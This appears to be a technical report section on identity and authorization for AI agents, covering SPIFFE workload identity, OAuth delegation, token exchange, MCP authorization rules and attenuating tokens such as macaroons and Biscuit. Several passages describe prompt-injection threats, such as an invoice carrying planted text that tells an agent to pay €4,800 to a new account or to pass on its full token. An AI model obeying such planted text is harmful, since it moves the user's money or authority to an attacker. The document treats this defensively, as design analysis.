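Two containers from the same image normally match the same selectors, so they get the same name. This is deliberate, since SPIFFE defines a workload as software deployed for a single purpose, which may have many running instances that all perform the same task. *Agent identity and access management* describes the same result in Kubernetes, where every replica under one service account receives one identity. If the two containers run on different machines, each machine's helper generates its own keys, so a service that records the public key could at least tell the two copies apart.

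Even that may fail on the same machine, because the helper hands out SVIDs it has already stored. The WIT-SVID specification explicitly allows an issuer to give instances of one workload on one host the same credential, or different credentials with the same key, though implementers should consider the effect on auditing and revocation. The instances may also share the credential's unique identifier. An administrator at the accounts firm who wanted to block one of Ana's subagents could find that its credential also belonged to four others.

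The firm can fix this by having its platform start each container with a different label and register each label under its own name. *AIP* objects that certificates take too long to issue for short-lived agents. Signing is unlikely to be the bottleneck, since SPIRE's default limit is 500 signatures per second per network address and the firm never runs more than 240 instances. But a new registration takes time to reach the helper. By default, the server reloads its entries every five seconds and the helper checks for changes every five seconds, so a subagent could wait about ten seconds for its own name, which is a sixth of its lifetime if it runs for one minute. The objection therefore has some force for very brief subagents, unless they can share a stored identity.

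The firm could register 240 names in advance and lend one to each new instance. It would then have to replace the key before lending a name again, or an instance that had the name earlier could keep using it.

Forking is a common way for an operating system to start a process by duplicating an existing one. The new process begins with a copy of the old one's memory, including any private key, so both can produce valid signatures. The new process has its own process ID, but it inherits the user ID and container that SPIRE inspects, so if it requests another SVID, it gets the same name. The platform can avoid this by putting the new process in a separately registered container and starting it without the old key. Subagents that run as separate conversations inside one process share a process ID, so SPIRE can't distinguish them.

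A snapshot is a saved copy of a running program's memory, which platforms use to start programs quickly. If the snapshot contains a valid key, every copy restored from it can use that key until it expires. An old snapshot is safer because its key has expired, so the restored program has to ask for a new SVID. A snapshot of an entire machine is riskier because it also copies SPIRE's helper and the credential that identifies the helper to the server. One SPIRE setting keeps the helper's key only in memory, so the helper must prove its machine's identity again after a restart. But restoring a snapshot brings back the key in memory without restarting the helper, so the restored helper could continue under the original machine's identity. The firm should therefore take snapshots before any keys exist and make each copy request its own after it is restored.

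Hardware prevents some of this copying. When a private key is in a TPM, software sends data to the chip for signing and never receives the key. A snapshot restored on another machine therefore can't sign with that key. Two processes on the original machine can still both get signatures from the chip, so the key is better evidence of which machine is calling than of which instance is. A firm that uses a TPM only for SPIRE's machine check gets even less protection, because the helper creates the workloads' keys in software.

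A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a processor that protects a program even from the machine's operating system. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) proposes binding each access token to the environment's measurement, essentially a hash of the code loaded into it, so that a compromised process elsewhere on the machine can't reuse the token. The measurement doesn't identify a unique instance, because two environments loaded with the same code have the same measurement, and Otsuka and colleagues note that an operator can replicate them across machines. Each environment needs to generate its own key after it starts to be distinguishable from the others.

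Attestation is much better at showing that a caller is one of the firm's accounts agents than at showing which one. It can identify the deployment without changes, but to identify individual instances, the platform has to give each one a separate registration and a fresh key.

### Who holds the credential when the model is rented

If the firm rents its model through a provider's API, the program that calls the model still holds the credentials. This program runs on the firm's machines, with one credential for the provider and others that it obtains for the invoice and payment systems. SPIRE inspects only the program, so the program's SVID would stay the same if it sent its next request to a different model.

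The model doesn't need any of these credentials. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft on combining existing standards for agents, forbids giving the model access to them, so that planted text can't get it to reveal them.

That rule is easy to break by accident. The program sends the whole context to the provider, so a debugging tool that prints the program's settings could send an access token too. A less obvious risk arises if the agent can run commands that the model writes. A command that runs as the same user in the same container matches the same selectors, so it can get the agent's SVID from SPIRE's helper. SPIFFE assumes that workloads are isolated well enough to prevent one from stealing another's credentials, and leaves that isolation to the operator. The accounts firm should run such commands in a separate container that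 matches no registration entry.

### Putting a hash of the weights into the identity

Otsuka and colleagues describe a framework that also ties an agent's identity to its model. It puts a hash of the model's parameters and software version in the agent's decentralised identifier document, a public record that lets others check the agent's credentials without a central identity provider. Any change to the model then invalidates the identity. This could expose a substituted model, as could the signed manifest that the Coalition for Secure AI suggests.

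A hash identifies a model's weights well if someone trustworthy computes it. A compromised program could report the approved hash while using other weights, so the check needs support from something like a trusted execution environment. A firm that rents its model can't compute the hash and must rely on what the provider reports. Otsuka and colleagues describe SVIP, a protocol that uses a model's internal state to show that a particular model produced a particular output. This addresses model substitution more directly than a hash of a stored file does.

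The hash is the same for all 240 instances and for a stolen copy. It also changes with every update, however small, whether the firm trains the model further or converts the weights to a more compact number format. If the hash were the agent's identity, the firm would have to move the agent's permissions to a new identity after each update, even though its job and owner hadn't changed.

A hash of the weights could work the way a container image ID does in SPIRE. The image ID is the same for every copy and changes with every new build, and SPIRE uses it as one of several selectors, separate from the workload's name. After an update, the administrator would add the new hash to the list of approved values, and the accounts agent would keep its name and permissions.

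### What a valid identity leaves open

Even a correct name, key and weights hash don't fully close the gap between container and content. Otsuka and colleagues use "content" to mean the weights, the instructions and the intent behind the next tool call. Hashes can cover the weights and the firm's fixed instructions, but not the intent, which depends partly on text the agent hasn't read yet.

Suppose an invoice from one of Ana's 12 suppliers contains planted text that tells the agent to send €4,800, which is below Ana's limit, to a new bank account. The subagent that reads it has a valid SVID, and if it follows the instruction, its program signs a genuine proof for the payment request. A trusted execution environment wouldn't help, because it guarantees that the approved code is running, and the approved code passed the planted text to the model. The subagent's user ID, container image and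 weights haven't changed, so SPIRE would renew its certificate on schedule.

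## Giving an agent a user's authority through OAuth

A SPIFFE credential identifies the accounts agent but not Ana, the employee it is working for. OAuth can supply her name. *Web Authorization Protocol* (2026), the charter of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) group that maintains OAuth, describes it as a way for users to give third-party applications limited access without sharing their long-term credentials. The charter's example is a photo site whose users let a printing site fetch their private pictures. The version of the charter approved in June 2026 adds automated agents that act for users.

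### Ana's consent, step by step

Kasselman and colleagues recommend OAuth's ordinary authorization code flow for a user who delegates to an agent. When Ana first connects the accounts agent to the invoice and payment systems, it works like this:

1. The agent's program generates a random secret and keeps it. It then sends Ana's browser to the authorization server with the agent's client identifier, the access it wants, a return address and a hash of the secret.
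2. Ana signs in at the authorization server, preferably with a passkey, a login key that a fake website can't capture. The agent never handles her password.
3. The server shows Ana a consent screen, which might read "Accounts agent wants to read invoices and schedule payments". She approves.
4. The server sends her browser back to the agent's return address with a code that works once and expires quickly.
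5. The agent's program sends the code and the random secret straight to the server, and authenticates itself with its workload credential. Somebody who intercepted the code would have neither.
6. The server issues an access token, and the program attaches it to each request.

In step 1, the program requests access using scopes, which are short labels that each service defines. The accounts agent might request "invoices:read" and "payments:schedule". Neither label specifies Ana's 12 suppliers or her €5,000 limit, so the invoice and payment systems have to look those up under her name. If they do, the agent can't exceed Ana's authority, but it can still use all of that authority even when its task concerns a single invoice.

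The server may also issue a refresh token, which lets the program get new access tokens without sending Ana back to the consent screen. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) explain in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that OAuth had to let access continue while the user was offline. Their typical case is an online calendar that reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline. The calendar does much the same thing every night, so the traveller knows what she agreed to, whereas Ana can't be sure what she has agreed to let the agent do.

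### One name or two

A program can pass a user's authority to a service in two forms, which *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* calls impersonation and delegation. The IETF published this standard, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, as RFC 8693 in January 2020.

Under impersonation, the agent's token names only Ana, so the logs are as misleading as if the agent had used her login. But the token is less dangerous than her login because it can be limited to a single service, five minutes or one use. Impersonation may also be necessary for systems that accept only user accounts. However, the payment system can't enforce a rule such as "agents may not change a supplier's bank account" if it can't detect that an agent is calling.

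Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token names both the user and the agent, so the payment system can check both that Ana may make this payment and that the accounts agent may make payments at all.

An ordinary OAuth token often contains two names. Many servers issue tokens as JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), a signed format whose fields are called claims. The "sub" (subject) claim names Ana, and the "client_id" claim names the software that requested the token. Kasselman and colleagues put the agent's identity in "client_id" and require services to consider both claims. This works if the agent is the OAuth client. But Ana might reach the accounts agent through a company chat application that hosts a dozen agents. The chat application would then be the client, and the token wouldn't identify the agent.

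### Token exchange and a worked token

Token exchange provides a separate place for the agent's name. Suppose Ana's main instance holds a token from her sign-in and needs one for the payment system. Its program authenticates to the authorization server and sends a request with these parameters:

| Parameter | Value in the example | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| grant_type | The fixed identifier for token exchange | The kind of request |
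| subject_token | Ana's token | Whose authority the agent wants to use |
| actor_token | The instance's own credential | Who will use that authority |
| audience | The payment system | Where the new token should work |
| scope | payments:schedule | What the new token should permit |

Each of the two tokens also comes with a label for its type. The server validates both tokens, applies its own policy and returns a new token. Decoded, the new token could contain these claims:

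```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.firm.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.firm.example",
  "sub": "ana@firm.example",
  "scope": "payments:schedule",
  "exp": 1796115900,
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://firm.example/accounts-agent/instance-117"
  }
}
```

The "iss" claim identifies the authorization server that issued the token, and "aud" (audience) identifies the only service that should accept it. The "exp" claim is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 09:05 UTC on 1 December 2026. The "act" claim identifies the actor, instance 117 of the accounts agent.

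If the instance uses this token to request a €6,000 payment, the payment system finds Ana's name under "sub", looks up her limit and rejects the request. If the instance presents the token to the invoice system, that system rejects it because it isn't the token's audience. A €4,900 payment to any of her suppliers would go through, since the claims don't include an amount or a payee.

The standard leaves many choices to whoever runs the authorization server. A request without an actor token can produce only impersonation, but including one doesn't guarantee delegation, because the server decides whether to issue a token that names both the user and the agent. The server can also let programs exchange tokens without authenticating themselves, though Jones and colleagues warn that anyone with a stolen token could then exchange it for others.

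A careless token request can give an agent more access than it needs. A single request that lists two scopes and two services covers both scopes at both services, so the accounts agent should request its invoice and payment tokens separately. Exchanging a token also doesn't cancel it, so Ana's original token remains usable until it expires or somebody revokes it.

Ana's token can include a "may_act" claim, which names a party that may act for her. The authorization server can check this claim before issuing a token to the agent. But Jones and colleagues don't specify how a program obtains Ana's token, or how anyone asks her whether the accounts agent may use it.

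### Asking Ana about a particular agent

*OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath and Dissanayaka, 2025) adds that question to the ordinary consent flow. When the chat application sends Ana to the authorization server, it includes the agent's identifier in a "requested_actor" parameter. The consent screen should then show the chat application, the agent and the requested scopes. Once Ana agrees, the server ties the one-time code to her, the application and the agent. To redeem the code, the application must present a valid token belonging to the agent, and the server checks that Ana approved that agent. The resulting access token names all three.

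This would fix the chat application's missing name, but it would work poorly if each instance had its own identifier, because the actor's identifier has to match the one Ana approved. If her 10 daily tasks used 60 instances, she would face 60 consent screens a day. It would make more sense for Ana to approve the deployment and for the authorization server to treat every registered instance of it as covered. A separate individual draft from May 2026, *OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertions using Actor Tokens*, addresses how to identify instances. Participants in an IETF discussion the following month described its instance identifier as separate from an identifier for the class.

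South and colleagues propose having Ana herself sign the grant. Their design uses three tokens. An ordinary ID token describes Ana, and an agent-ID token describes the agent, possibly including its capabilities and limitations. A delegation token refers to both of these tokens and authorises the agent to act for Ana. The delegation token should include an expiry time or an address for checking revocation. It can also contain a summary of the agent's goal and an address for audit records.

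Ana's signature would be better evidence of her consent than an entry in the authorization server's database, but she would need a signing key and software that shows her exactly what she is signing. Few offices provide these for routine work. If the server already keeps a reliable record of her consent, a signature adds little inside the firm. It could matter more in a dispute with an outside service that didn't trust the firm's records.

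### Putting the payment in the grant

A scope like "payments:schedule" is too coarse for a grant that should cover one invoice. The IETF standard *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396) lets a program send structured details instead. For one of Ana's invoices, they might look like this:

```json
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "supplier_payment",
  "actions": ["schedule"],
  "supplier": "S-07",
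  "invoice": "2026-1184",
  "amount": "480.00",
  "currency": "EUR"
}]
```

The authorization server can show these details to Ana and put them in the access token. The payment system then compares the request with the token and refuses a payment of €4,800, even though that is below Ana's limit. This check also helps against the compromised proxy that a DPoP proof can't stop, because a changed amount no longer matches the token.

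The standard provides a container for these details, but each service has to define its own fields. The authorization server then needs rules for which details to accept and how to display them. Adoption is uneven. DeCock (2026), in *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL*, advises developers to start modelling their permissions this way. DeCock works at Duende, which sells authorization server software, and wrote in August that the company was still considering support for the standard, more than three years after the standard was published.

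South and colleagues suggest that users describe an agent's limits in ordinary language and a language model converts them into formal rules, which the user then reviews. Ana might write "check this month's invoices from these three suppliers, but don't pay anything" and receive a list of three supplier numbers with read permission. The model can convert her sentence incorrectly, so her review matters. After she approves the rules, conventional software enforces them, and planted text can't change them.

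South and colleagues favour rules about resources, such as files and databases, over rules about tasks. A computer can reliably check whether an invoice belongs to supplier 7, but it is much harder to check whether opening that invoice helps with "preparing the quarterly report".

### Asking again, on Ana's phone

Ana may have closed her browser by the time the agent is ready to pay. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a specification from the OpenID Foundation, lets the agent's program request her approval through the authorization server without a browser redirect. The server sends a notification to Ana's phone, and the agent receives a token only if she approves the request there.

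This is much stronger than a confirmation box in the agent's own window, because the payment system can't verify that anyone clicked the box or that it described the payment correctly. Kasselman and colleagues forbid treating a local confirmation as sufficient authorization. They want the agent's program to turn it into a grant from the authorization server, for example through CIBA.

They also point out a problem with CIBA: the client has to start the process. The need for approval may become apparent only in the middle of a task, when a service receives a request and flags it as risky. *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge*, an early draft, addresses this case. DeCock illustrates it with an agent that is about to wire $5,000 and already has a valid token. The payment service rejects the request and returns a signed description of the operation, using the structured details of RFC 9396.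 The agent passes this description to the authorization server, which decides who has to approve the operation. That could be the user, another owner of the account or a compliance department. After the approval, the agent gets a token for that operation and sends the request again.

Because the payment service signs the description, the agent can't show Ana a harmless payment and submit a different one. The accounts firm's payment system could require this approval for every new bank account and let routine payments through without it. But Ana can check only the details that the service includes in the description. A screen showing only "€4,800 to supplier 7" wouldn't alert her to a changed account number.

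### When another company runs the payment system

So far, one authorization server has issued all the tokens. If an outside company ran the payment system, it would probably have its own authorization server, and Ana might have to sign in and consent there too. The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, an IETF draft, avoids the extra step when the outside server "already trusts" the firm's identity provider for single sign-on.

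The agent first sends the assertion from Ana's sign-in to the firm's identity provider, which returns a signed grant addressed to the payment company's authorization server. The agent then exchanges the grant at that server for an access token. The sign-in assertion may come from OpenID Connect, the usual login layer on top of OAuth, or from SAML, so a firm that still uses SAML for staff logins wouldn't have to replace it first. Parecki (2026), who co-wrote the draft, reported in May that the latest version used feedback from implementers, especially those with SAML sign-on.

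A broader specification, *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, uses the same two steps but doesn't require a sign-in assertion. According to DeCock, the payment company can tell who originally authorised the request and that the firm's server confirmed it.

With the identity assertion grant, the firm's administrators can decide which services the agent may reach, and Ana may never see a consent screen. This suits a workplace fairly well. OAuth calls the person who consents the "resource owner", but the firm owns the invoices, and permission to read them never really came from Ana's click. For her personal calendar, an administrator's decision would be a poor substitute for her own consent.

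### Extend OAuth or replace it

Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and each version expires after six months. A draft gains standing when a working group adopts it, and more when the IETF approves it as a numbered standard. *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026) records the OAuth group's discussion on 1 June of 32 drafts on agents and delegation from the preceding six months. Seven of them dealt with the mechanics of delegation alone. George Fletcher, who had used Claude to find and sort the drafts, told the group there were more than he could process.

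Kasselman and colleagues argue for writing fewer new protocols, and their draft combines existing ones into a model called the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). The agent authenticates with a workload credential, obtains Ana's authority through OAuth and uses token exchange to reach other services. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account of how the draft came about, describes the problem as an "assembly gap" rather than a lack of standards. Their approach is persuasive for most of the accounts firm's needs, but the draft leaves open how to translate a task into the permissions it requires, which is much of the difficulty with agents.

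Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, thinks agents need something other than OAuth. In the June discussion, he argued that OAuth "doesn't have the right foundation for what we need", but advised people whose needs it meets to keep using it. Hardt's *AAuth Protocol* (2026) builds on signed web requests and key discovery. It supports four arrangements, ranging from identity-based access, where the resource grants or denies access based on the agent's identity, to a federated arrangement of four parties. In June, Hardt reported three deployments and four more on the way.

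*DAAP* (2026), an individual draft from August, takes almost the opposite view. It acknowledges that instances appear dynamically and delegate to one another, but argues that these characteristics "do not justify replacing OAuth". It proposes a strict profile of OAuth that removes unsafe options. Other proposals aim to standardise what different extensions have in common. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing specifications don't define a consistent way to represent actors across token types. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines cross-domain identity, policy, evidence of consent and onward delegation.

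The table shows where the main proposals stood in the second half of 2026.

| Proposal | Backers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation tokens of South and colleagues | Researchers at MIT, Oxford and elsewhere | Research proposal |
| Consent to a named agent | Senarath and Dissanayaka, of the software company WSO2 | Individual draft; the IETF's record shows it expired in February 2026 |
| Rich Authorization Requests | IETF OAuth group | Standard since May 2023 |
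| CIBA | OpenID Foundation | Finished specification |
| Transaction Authorization Challenge | Rosomakho, of Zscaler | Early draft; on the IETF's July 2026 agenda |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | IETF OAuth group | Adopted draft |
| Identity chaining across domains | IETF OAuth group | Approved as a proposed standard |
| AIMS | Authors from Amazon, OpenAI, Okta and others | Adopted by the IETF's workload identity group, WIMSE, by September 2026 |
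| AAuth | Hardt, of Hellō | Individual draft, tenth revision in August 2026 |

*Web Authorization Protocol (oauth)* listed the OAuth group's nine active adopted drafts in mid-June, and none had a title about agents. One covers authenticating OAuth clients with SPIFFE credentials, which the accounts agent would need in step 5 of the consent flow. The group has so far prioritized general components that agents can use. Its chair told the June meeting that adopted documents came first, and that new ones needed discussion and people willing to deploy them.

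Kasselman's comments at the same meeting suggest that both approaches have a place. Existing OAuth systems need fixes that let people proceed now, whereas replacing the infrastructure could take nearly a decade. The accounts firm can't wait that long, and using delegation tokens today wouldn't prevent it from adopting AAuth later.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced, is a common way to connect agents to tools and data. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits, so MCP's access rules affect far more agents than most IETF drafts do. The current rules, published on 28 July as Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), are built on OAuth 2.1, a draft that combines OAuth with its later security advice.

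Authorisation is optional in MCP. A server that supports it over the web should follow MCP's authorisation rules. A tool that runs as a local program and communicates with the agent through standard input and output should instead take its credentials from its environment.

Suppose the firm puts its invoice system behind an MCP server. When the agent first sends a request without a token, the server refuses it and tells the agent where to find a description of the server. The agent must use this description to find the right authorization server. It then identifies itself, preferably with a web address where the authorization server can read the agent's details. This method replaces automatic registration, which the new revision keeps only for compatibility with older servers.

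Ana then goes through the consent flow, with two extra precautions. The agent must name the MCP server it wants to use, both when it sends Ana to consent and when it redeems the code. It must also record which authorization server should reply, and compare this with any issuer named in the reply before sending the code anywhere. Otherwise, a hostile server might trick the agent into handing over a code issued by another server.

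The MCP server must not accept or pass on any token that wasn't issued for it. It also can't call the payment system with the token it received from Ana's agent. It needs another token for that, which it could get through token exchange. *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook* notes that the audience rule, which binds each token to one server, has applied since mid-2025, before this revision.

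The rules for scopes are less strict. A server should announce the scopes that an operation needs, and the agent should request only those. If the agent later needs more, the server returns an "insufficient scope" error and the agent asks for a new token. But the agent should request its earlier scopes along with the new ones, so that it doesn't lose permissions it may need again. If Ana's agent reads invoices in the morning and needs to schedule a payment at noon, its next token permits both. An agent can therefore accumulate many permissions over a day even if each request adds only a few. The firm could prevent this by starting each task with a new grant.

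MCP's core rules identify the agent as an OAuth client and don't define a separate actor claim for an instance. They are a sound way to connect the accounts agent to an invoice server, but the firm would have to add its own way to tell instance 117 from the other 239. *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (Raj, 2026) describes one optional extension, from June, that uses the identity assertion grant to let a company's identity provider approve servers without a separate consent from each employee.

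### Consent to actions nobody has planned yet

The practical case for OAuth is strong. The accounts firm probably has an authorization server already, and its developers can find libraries and people who understand the usual mistakes. OAuth keeps Ana's password away from the agent, limits each token to a service and a period, and lets a token name both Ana and the agent. Replacing OAuth would mean rebuilding all of this and then persuading every service to accept the new protocol.

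Coarse scopes are the easiest of the common objections to answer, because RFC 9396 already allows precise grants. Each service still has to define its fields, and vendors have to support them. That may take years, but AAuth would require the same work, since somebody has to decide how to express "€480 to supplier 7" in any protocol.

The agent's unpredictability is harder to deal with. When Ana connects the agent in January, neither she nor the firm knows which steps it will choose in June, so her consent can't be a judgment about a payment it makes then. A refresh token extends her permission without requiring her to review what the agent does with it. This problem would remain under a different protocol, because it comes from asking a person to approve a course of action before anyone has chosen it.

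Asking for approval later, when the steps are known, leads to the careless approvals that NIST warned about, which South and colleagues call "prompt fatigue". If each of Ana's 60 daily instances made five requests and every request needed her approval, she would get 300 prompts in an eight-hour day, or one every 96 seconds. She would soon stop reading them. If only payments needed approval, and half of her 10 tasks ended in a payment, she would get five prompts.

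*OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows* (Jia and Peng, 2026) reduces the number of prompts by having the agent collect the scopes for a whole workflow and ask once. This saves Ana time, but the agent has to know its workflow in advance, and it holds permission to pay while it is still reading invoices. If an invoice contained planted instructions to pay someone, the agent would already have permission to follow them. With separate grants for reading and paying, the same invoice could at most lead the agent to request permission to pay, which the authorization server or Ana could refuse.

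South and colleagues recommend using fixed rules for common operations and asking the user about rare or sensitive ones. They acknowledge that sorting operations this way isn't easy, and that a mistake either bothers the user or lets something critical through. For payments, at least, the payment system can do the sorting from facts it has, such as the amount, the payee and whether the bank account is new. It can do this better than the agent, which may judge what is routine from an invoice it has just read.

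OAuth's consent screen therefore works unchanged for connecting an agent to a service, but it needs changes before it can serve as approval for particular actions. Ana can reasonably agree once to let the accounts agent read her suppliers' invoices, because an unexpected read can do only limited harm. A payment to a new account needs her approval at the time. The screen must show the amount and the account number, and she must get few enough other prompts that day to read those details.

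## Passing part of that authority to subagents

Ana's main instance, number 117, has a token that lets it read invoices and schedule payments for her. It starts five subagents, and one of them, instance 118, only needs to check supplier 7's invoices. If 117 gave 118 a copy of its token, and it was a bearer token, 118 could read all 12 suppliers' invoices and schedule payments up to €5,000, and everything it did would appear in the logs as 117's activity.

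The firm needs a record that shows 118 acting, and it needs 118 to have less authority than 117. Security engineers call the second requirement attenuation, which means that authority narrows as it passes from one party to the next and can never grow. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, warns that recording a delegation chain doesn't attenuate the authority passed along it. A token can list every party that received Ana's authority and still give the last one all of it.

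### What nested actor claims record

Token exchange records a chain by putting one "act" claim inside another. Suppose the authorization server issues a token that 118 can use at the invoice system. Decoded, it might contain these claims:

```json
{
  "aud": "https://invoices.firm.example",
  "sub": "ana@firm.example",
  "scope": "invoices:read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://firm.example/accounts-agent/instance-118",
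    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://firm.example/accounts-agent/instance-117"
    }
  }
}
```

The outer "act" claim identifies the current actor, 118. The inner one identifies 117, which held the authority before 118. If 118 started a subagent, the server would add another "act" claim around these two.

The token exchange standard by Jones and colleagues defines nested claims that let one token record the whole chain of delegation. The record is optional, as is naming any actor at all. Two recent papers describe the standard incorrectly. *AIP* states that token exchange produces a new token "with no record of the original authorization chain", and Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, write that an agent which delegates to another agent would need multiple nested tokens.

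When deciding whether to grant access, a service that follows the standard must consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". The invoice system may therefore consider Ana, the scope and instance 118, but not instance 117. If the firm wanted to block payments whenever the chain included an agent that reads email from strangers, the payment system couldn't apply that rule without violating the standard. The authorization server would have to apply it when deciding whether to issue the token.

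An investigator also learns little from the inner claims. They identify the actors but omit details such as expiry times and audiences, so 118's token doesn't show that 117 could schedule payments too. If all six of Ana's instances share one agent identity, as they would under Microsoft's default, both layers contain the same name. The standard doesn't specify whether the server should keep or merge these duplicates.

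The standard doesn't require 117 to sign anything either. *chain splicing writeup*, which appeared on the IETF's OAuth mailing list, points out that individual steps need no signature. The server signs the token as a whole, so the invoice system has to trust the server's record of who delegated to whom. That record could be false if the server checked that Ana's token and the actor's token were both valid, but not that they belonged to the same task.

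This is tolerable inside one firm, since every access decision depends on the authorization server anyway. It is a bigger problem when a chain passes through several companies' servers. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard has no interoperable rules for preserving and validating a chain across successive exchanges. This individual draft proposes six profiles, which differ in how much of the chain each service may see. McGuinness's draft, also an individual one, includes rules for tying earlier actors to their keys.

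### Asking the server for a smaller token

The server narrows the authority in the token's top-level claims. In the example, 117 can read and pay, but the server gave 118 only "invoices:read". Structured details could limit the token further, to supplier 7. Jones and colleagues mention getting a narrower token for a downstream service as one use of token exchange, and the token in their worked example lasts one minute.

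The standard allows the server to narrow authority but doesn't require it, so a badly configured server could issue a token with a wider scope than the one it received. The exchange also creates no tight link between the two tokens, so 118's could outlast 117's. The accounts firm would need to add rules to its server requiring that a subagent's scope lie within its parent's and that its token expire no later than its parent's.

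The server could easily issue a token for each subagent and tie it to the subagent's own key, but 117 would have to reach the server every time it started a subagent. *AIP* objects that every organisation needs its own authorization server, and that two organisations need an agreement before one can verify the other's tokens.

### Letting the holder narrow its own token

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token whose holder can narrow its authority without contacting anyone. A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions (called caveats) and a signature. A function called HMAC computes the signature by turning a secret key and a message into a short value. Anyone with the key can repeat the calculation, but nobody can feasibly work back from the value to the key.

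The service that will accept the macaroon keeps a root key. The signatures then form a chain:

```
sig_0 = HMAC(root key, identifier)
sig_1 = HMAC(sig_0, restriction_1)
sig_2 = HMAC(sig_1, restriction_2)
...
sig_i = HMAC(sig_(i-1), restriction_i)
```

A macaroon contains a list of restrictions and only the latest signature. To add a restriction, the holder computes a new signature using the current one as the key, then replaces the current signature with the new one in the copy it passes on. The service checks a macaroon by starting from the root key and recomputing every signature in order, using the listed restrictions. If the final signature matches, nobody has tampered with the list. The service then checks that the request satisfies every restriction.

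Suppose a holder has a macaroon with three restrictions and wants to delete the third. The shorter list is valid only with sig_2. The holder knows restriction_3 and that sig_3 = HMAC(sig_2, restriction_3), but HMAC doesn't reveal its key, which here is sig_2. Deleting the first restriction would require sig_0, which is further back in the chain. The holder could try to guess a signature, but even the 128-bit signatures that the paper suggests have about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values.

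Adding a looser restriction to a macaroon doesn't expand its authority, because a request has to satisfy every restriction. A macaroon limited to €5,000 keeps that limit if somebody appends "up to €10,000".

### Ana's grant, narrowed for one subagent

Suppose for now that a single accounts system handles both invoices and payments. At 09:00 it gives 117 a macaroon with four restrictions, which cover Ana's 12 suppliers, the two operations, the €5,000 limit and a 60-minute period. At 09:10, 117 adds three restrictions and passes the result to 118.

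| Limit | Instance 117's macaroon | What 117 adds | What 118 can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | S-01 to S-12 | S-07 only | Use supplier 7's records |
| Operations | Read, schedule payment | Read only | Read |
| Amount | Up to €5,000 | Nothing | Make no payments |
| Time | Until 10:00 | Until 09:15 | Work for 5 minutes |

Instance 118 receives all seven restrictions and sig_7. If it tries to pay €480 to supplier 7, the accounts system rejects the payment because the sixth restriction allows only reading. Instance 118 would need sig_5 to remove the sixth and seventh restrictions. It could still narrow the macaroon further for a subagent of its own, perhaps to a single invoice.

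This works only if 118 never obtains sig_4. A subagent forked from 117's process would inherit sig_4 and could use 117's full macaroon, so the platform has to start subagents in fresh processes.

A macaroon is a bearer token by default, but a restriction can require the presenter to sign with a particular private key. Instance 117 could add such a restriction to tie the macaroon to 118's key.

A restriction can also require confirmation from another service, a feature Birgisson and colleagues consider their main innovation. For example, the firm might want fresh proof that Ana is still signed in. To request it, 117 creates a new key and encrypts two copies. One copy goes to the sign-in service, along with the condition to check. The other is for the accounts system and is encrypted with the macaroon's current signature. If Ana is signed in, the sign-in service uses the key to make a second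 macaroon as proof. The accounts system decrypts its copy of the key to check that proof, even if the two services have no other connection.

However, a macaroon doesn't record who added each restriction. In the example, the accounts system can't tell that 117 added the last three. Dantuluri and Sundi rate macaroons as fully able to trace authority back to a person's grant. That rating seems too high unless the restrictions name each party.

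### Biscuit's public-key blocks

In practice, the firm's invoice and payment systems are separate. Each needs the root key to check a macaroon, and anyone with that key can create any macaroon. If the systems shared a key, an attacker who broke into the invoice system could make macaroons for payments. The firm could use a separate key for each system, but then 117 would need two macaroons. Outsiders, such as a company that runs the payment system, couldn't check the firm's macaroons without a key that also let them forge them.

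Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) presents a token that avoids this by using public-key signatures. The firm's authorization server signs the first block, which contains Ana's limits and a new public key. The matching private key travels with the token. Instance 117 uses that private key to sign a second block, which contains 118's restrictions and another new public key. It then gives 118 both blocks and the second private key, but not the first.

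Instance 118 can use its private key to add a third block. It can't remove the second, because the shortened token would need the first private key, which 118 doesn't have. Docs.rs' *Biscuit authentication and authorization token* explains that changing or removing a block makes the signature check fail. Hackage's *Auth.Biscuit.Token* describes sealed tokens, which don't carry a private key, so no more blocks can be added. Since 118 has no reason to start subagents, 117 could seal 118's token.

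According to Biscuit's specification, any system that knows the root public key can check a token. The invoice system, the payment system and an outside company could therefore all accept the same token, and none of them could forge one.

Birgisson and colleagues considered a public-key version but preferred HMAC because it was faster. On their server, an HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, while generating an RSA key pair took 54 milliseconds. Newer signature schemes have mostly removed this objection. *AIP* uses Biscuit with one of these schemes, and adding a delegation took half a millisecond on average, which is negligible for a subagent that runs for a minute.

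### Who decides how much to pass on

Macaroons and Biscuit prevent 118 from getting more authority than 117 has, but 117 can still pass on all of its authority. If the model running in 117 chooses what each subagent receives, text planted in an invoice could cause it to hand over its whole token. The platform that starts the subagents should make this choice instead.

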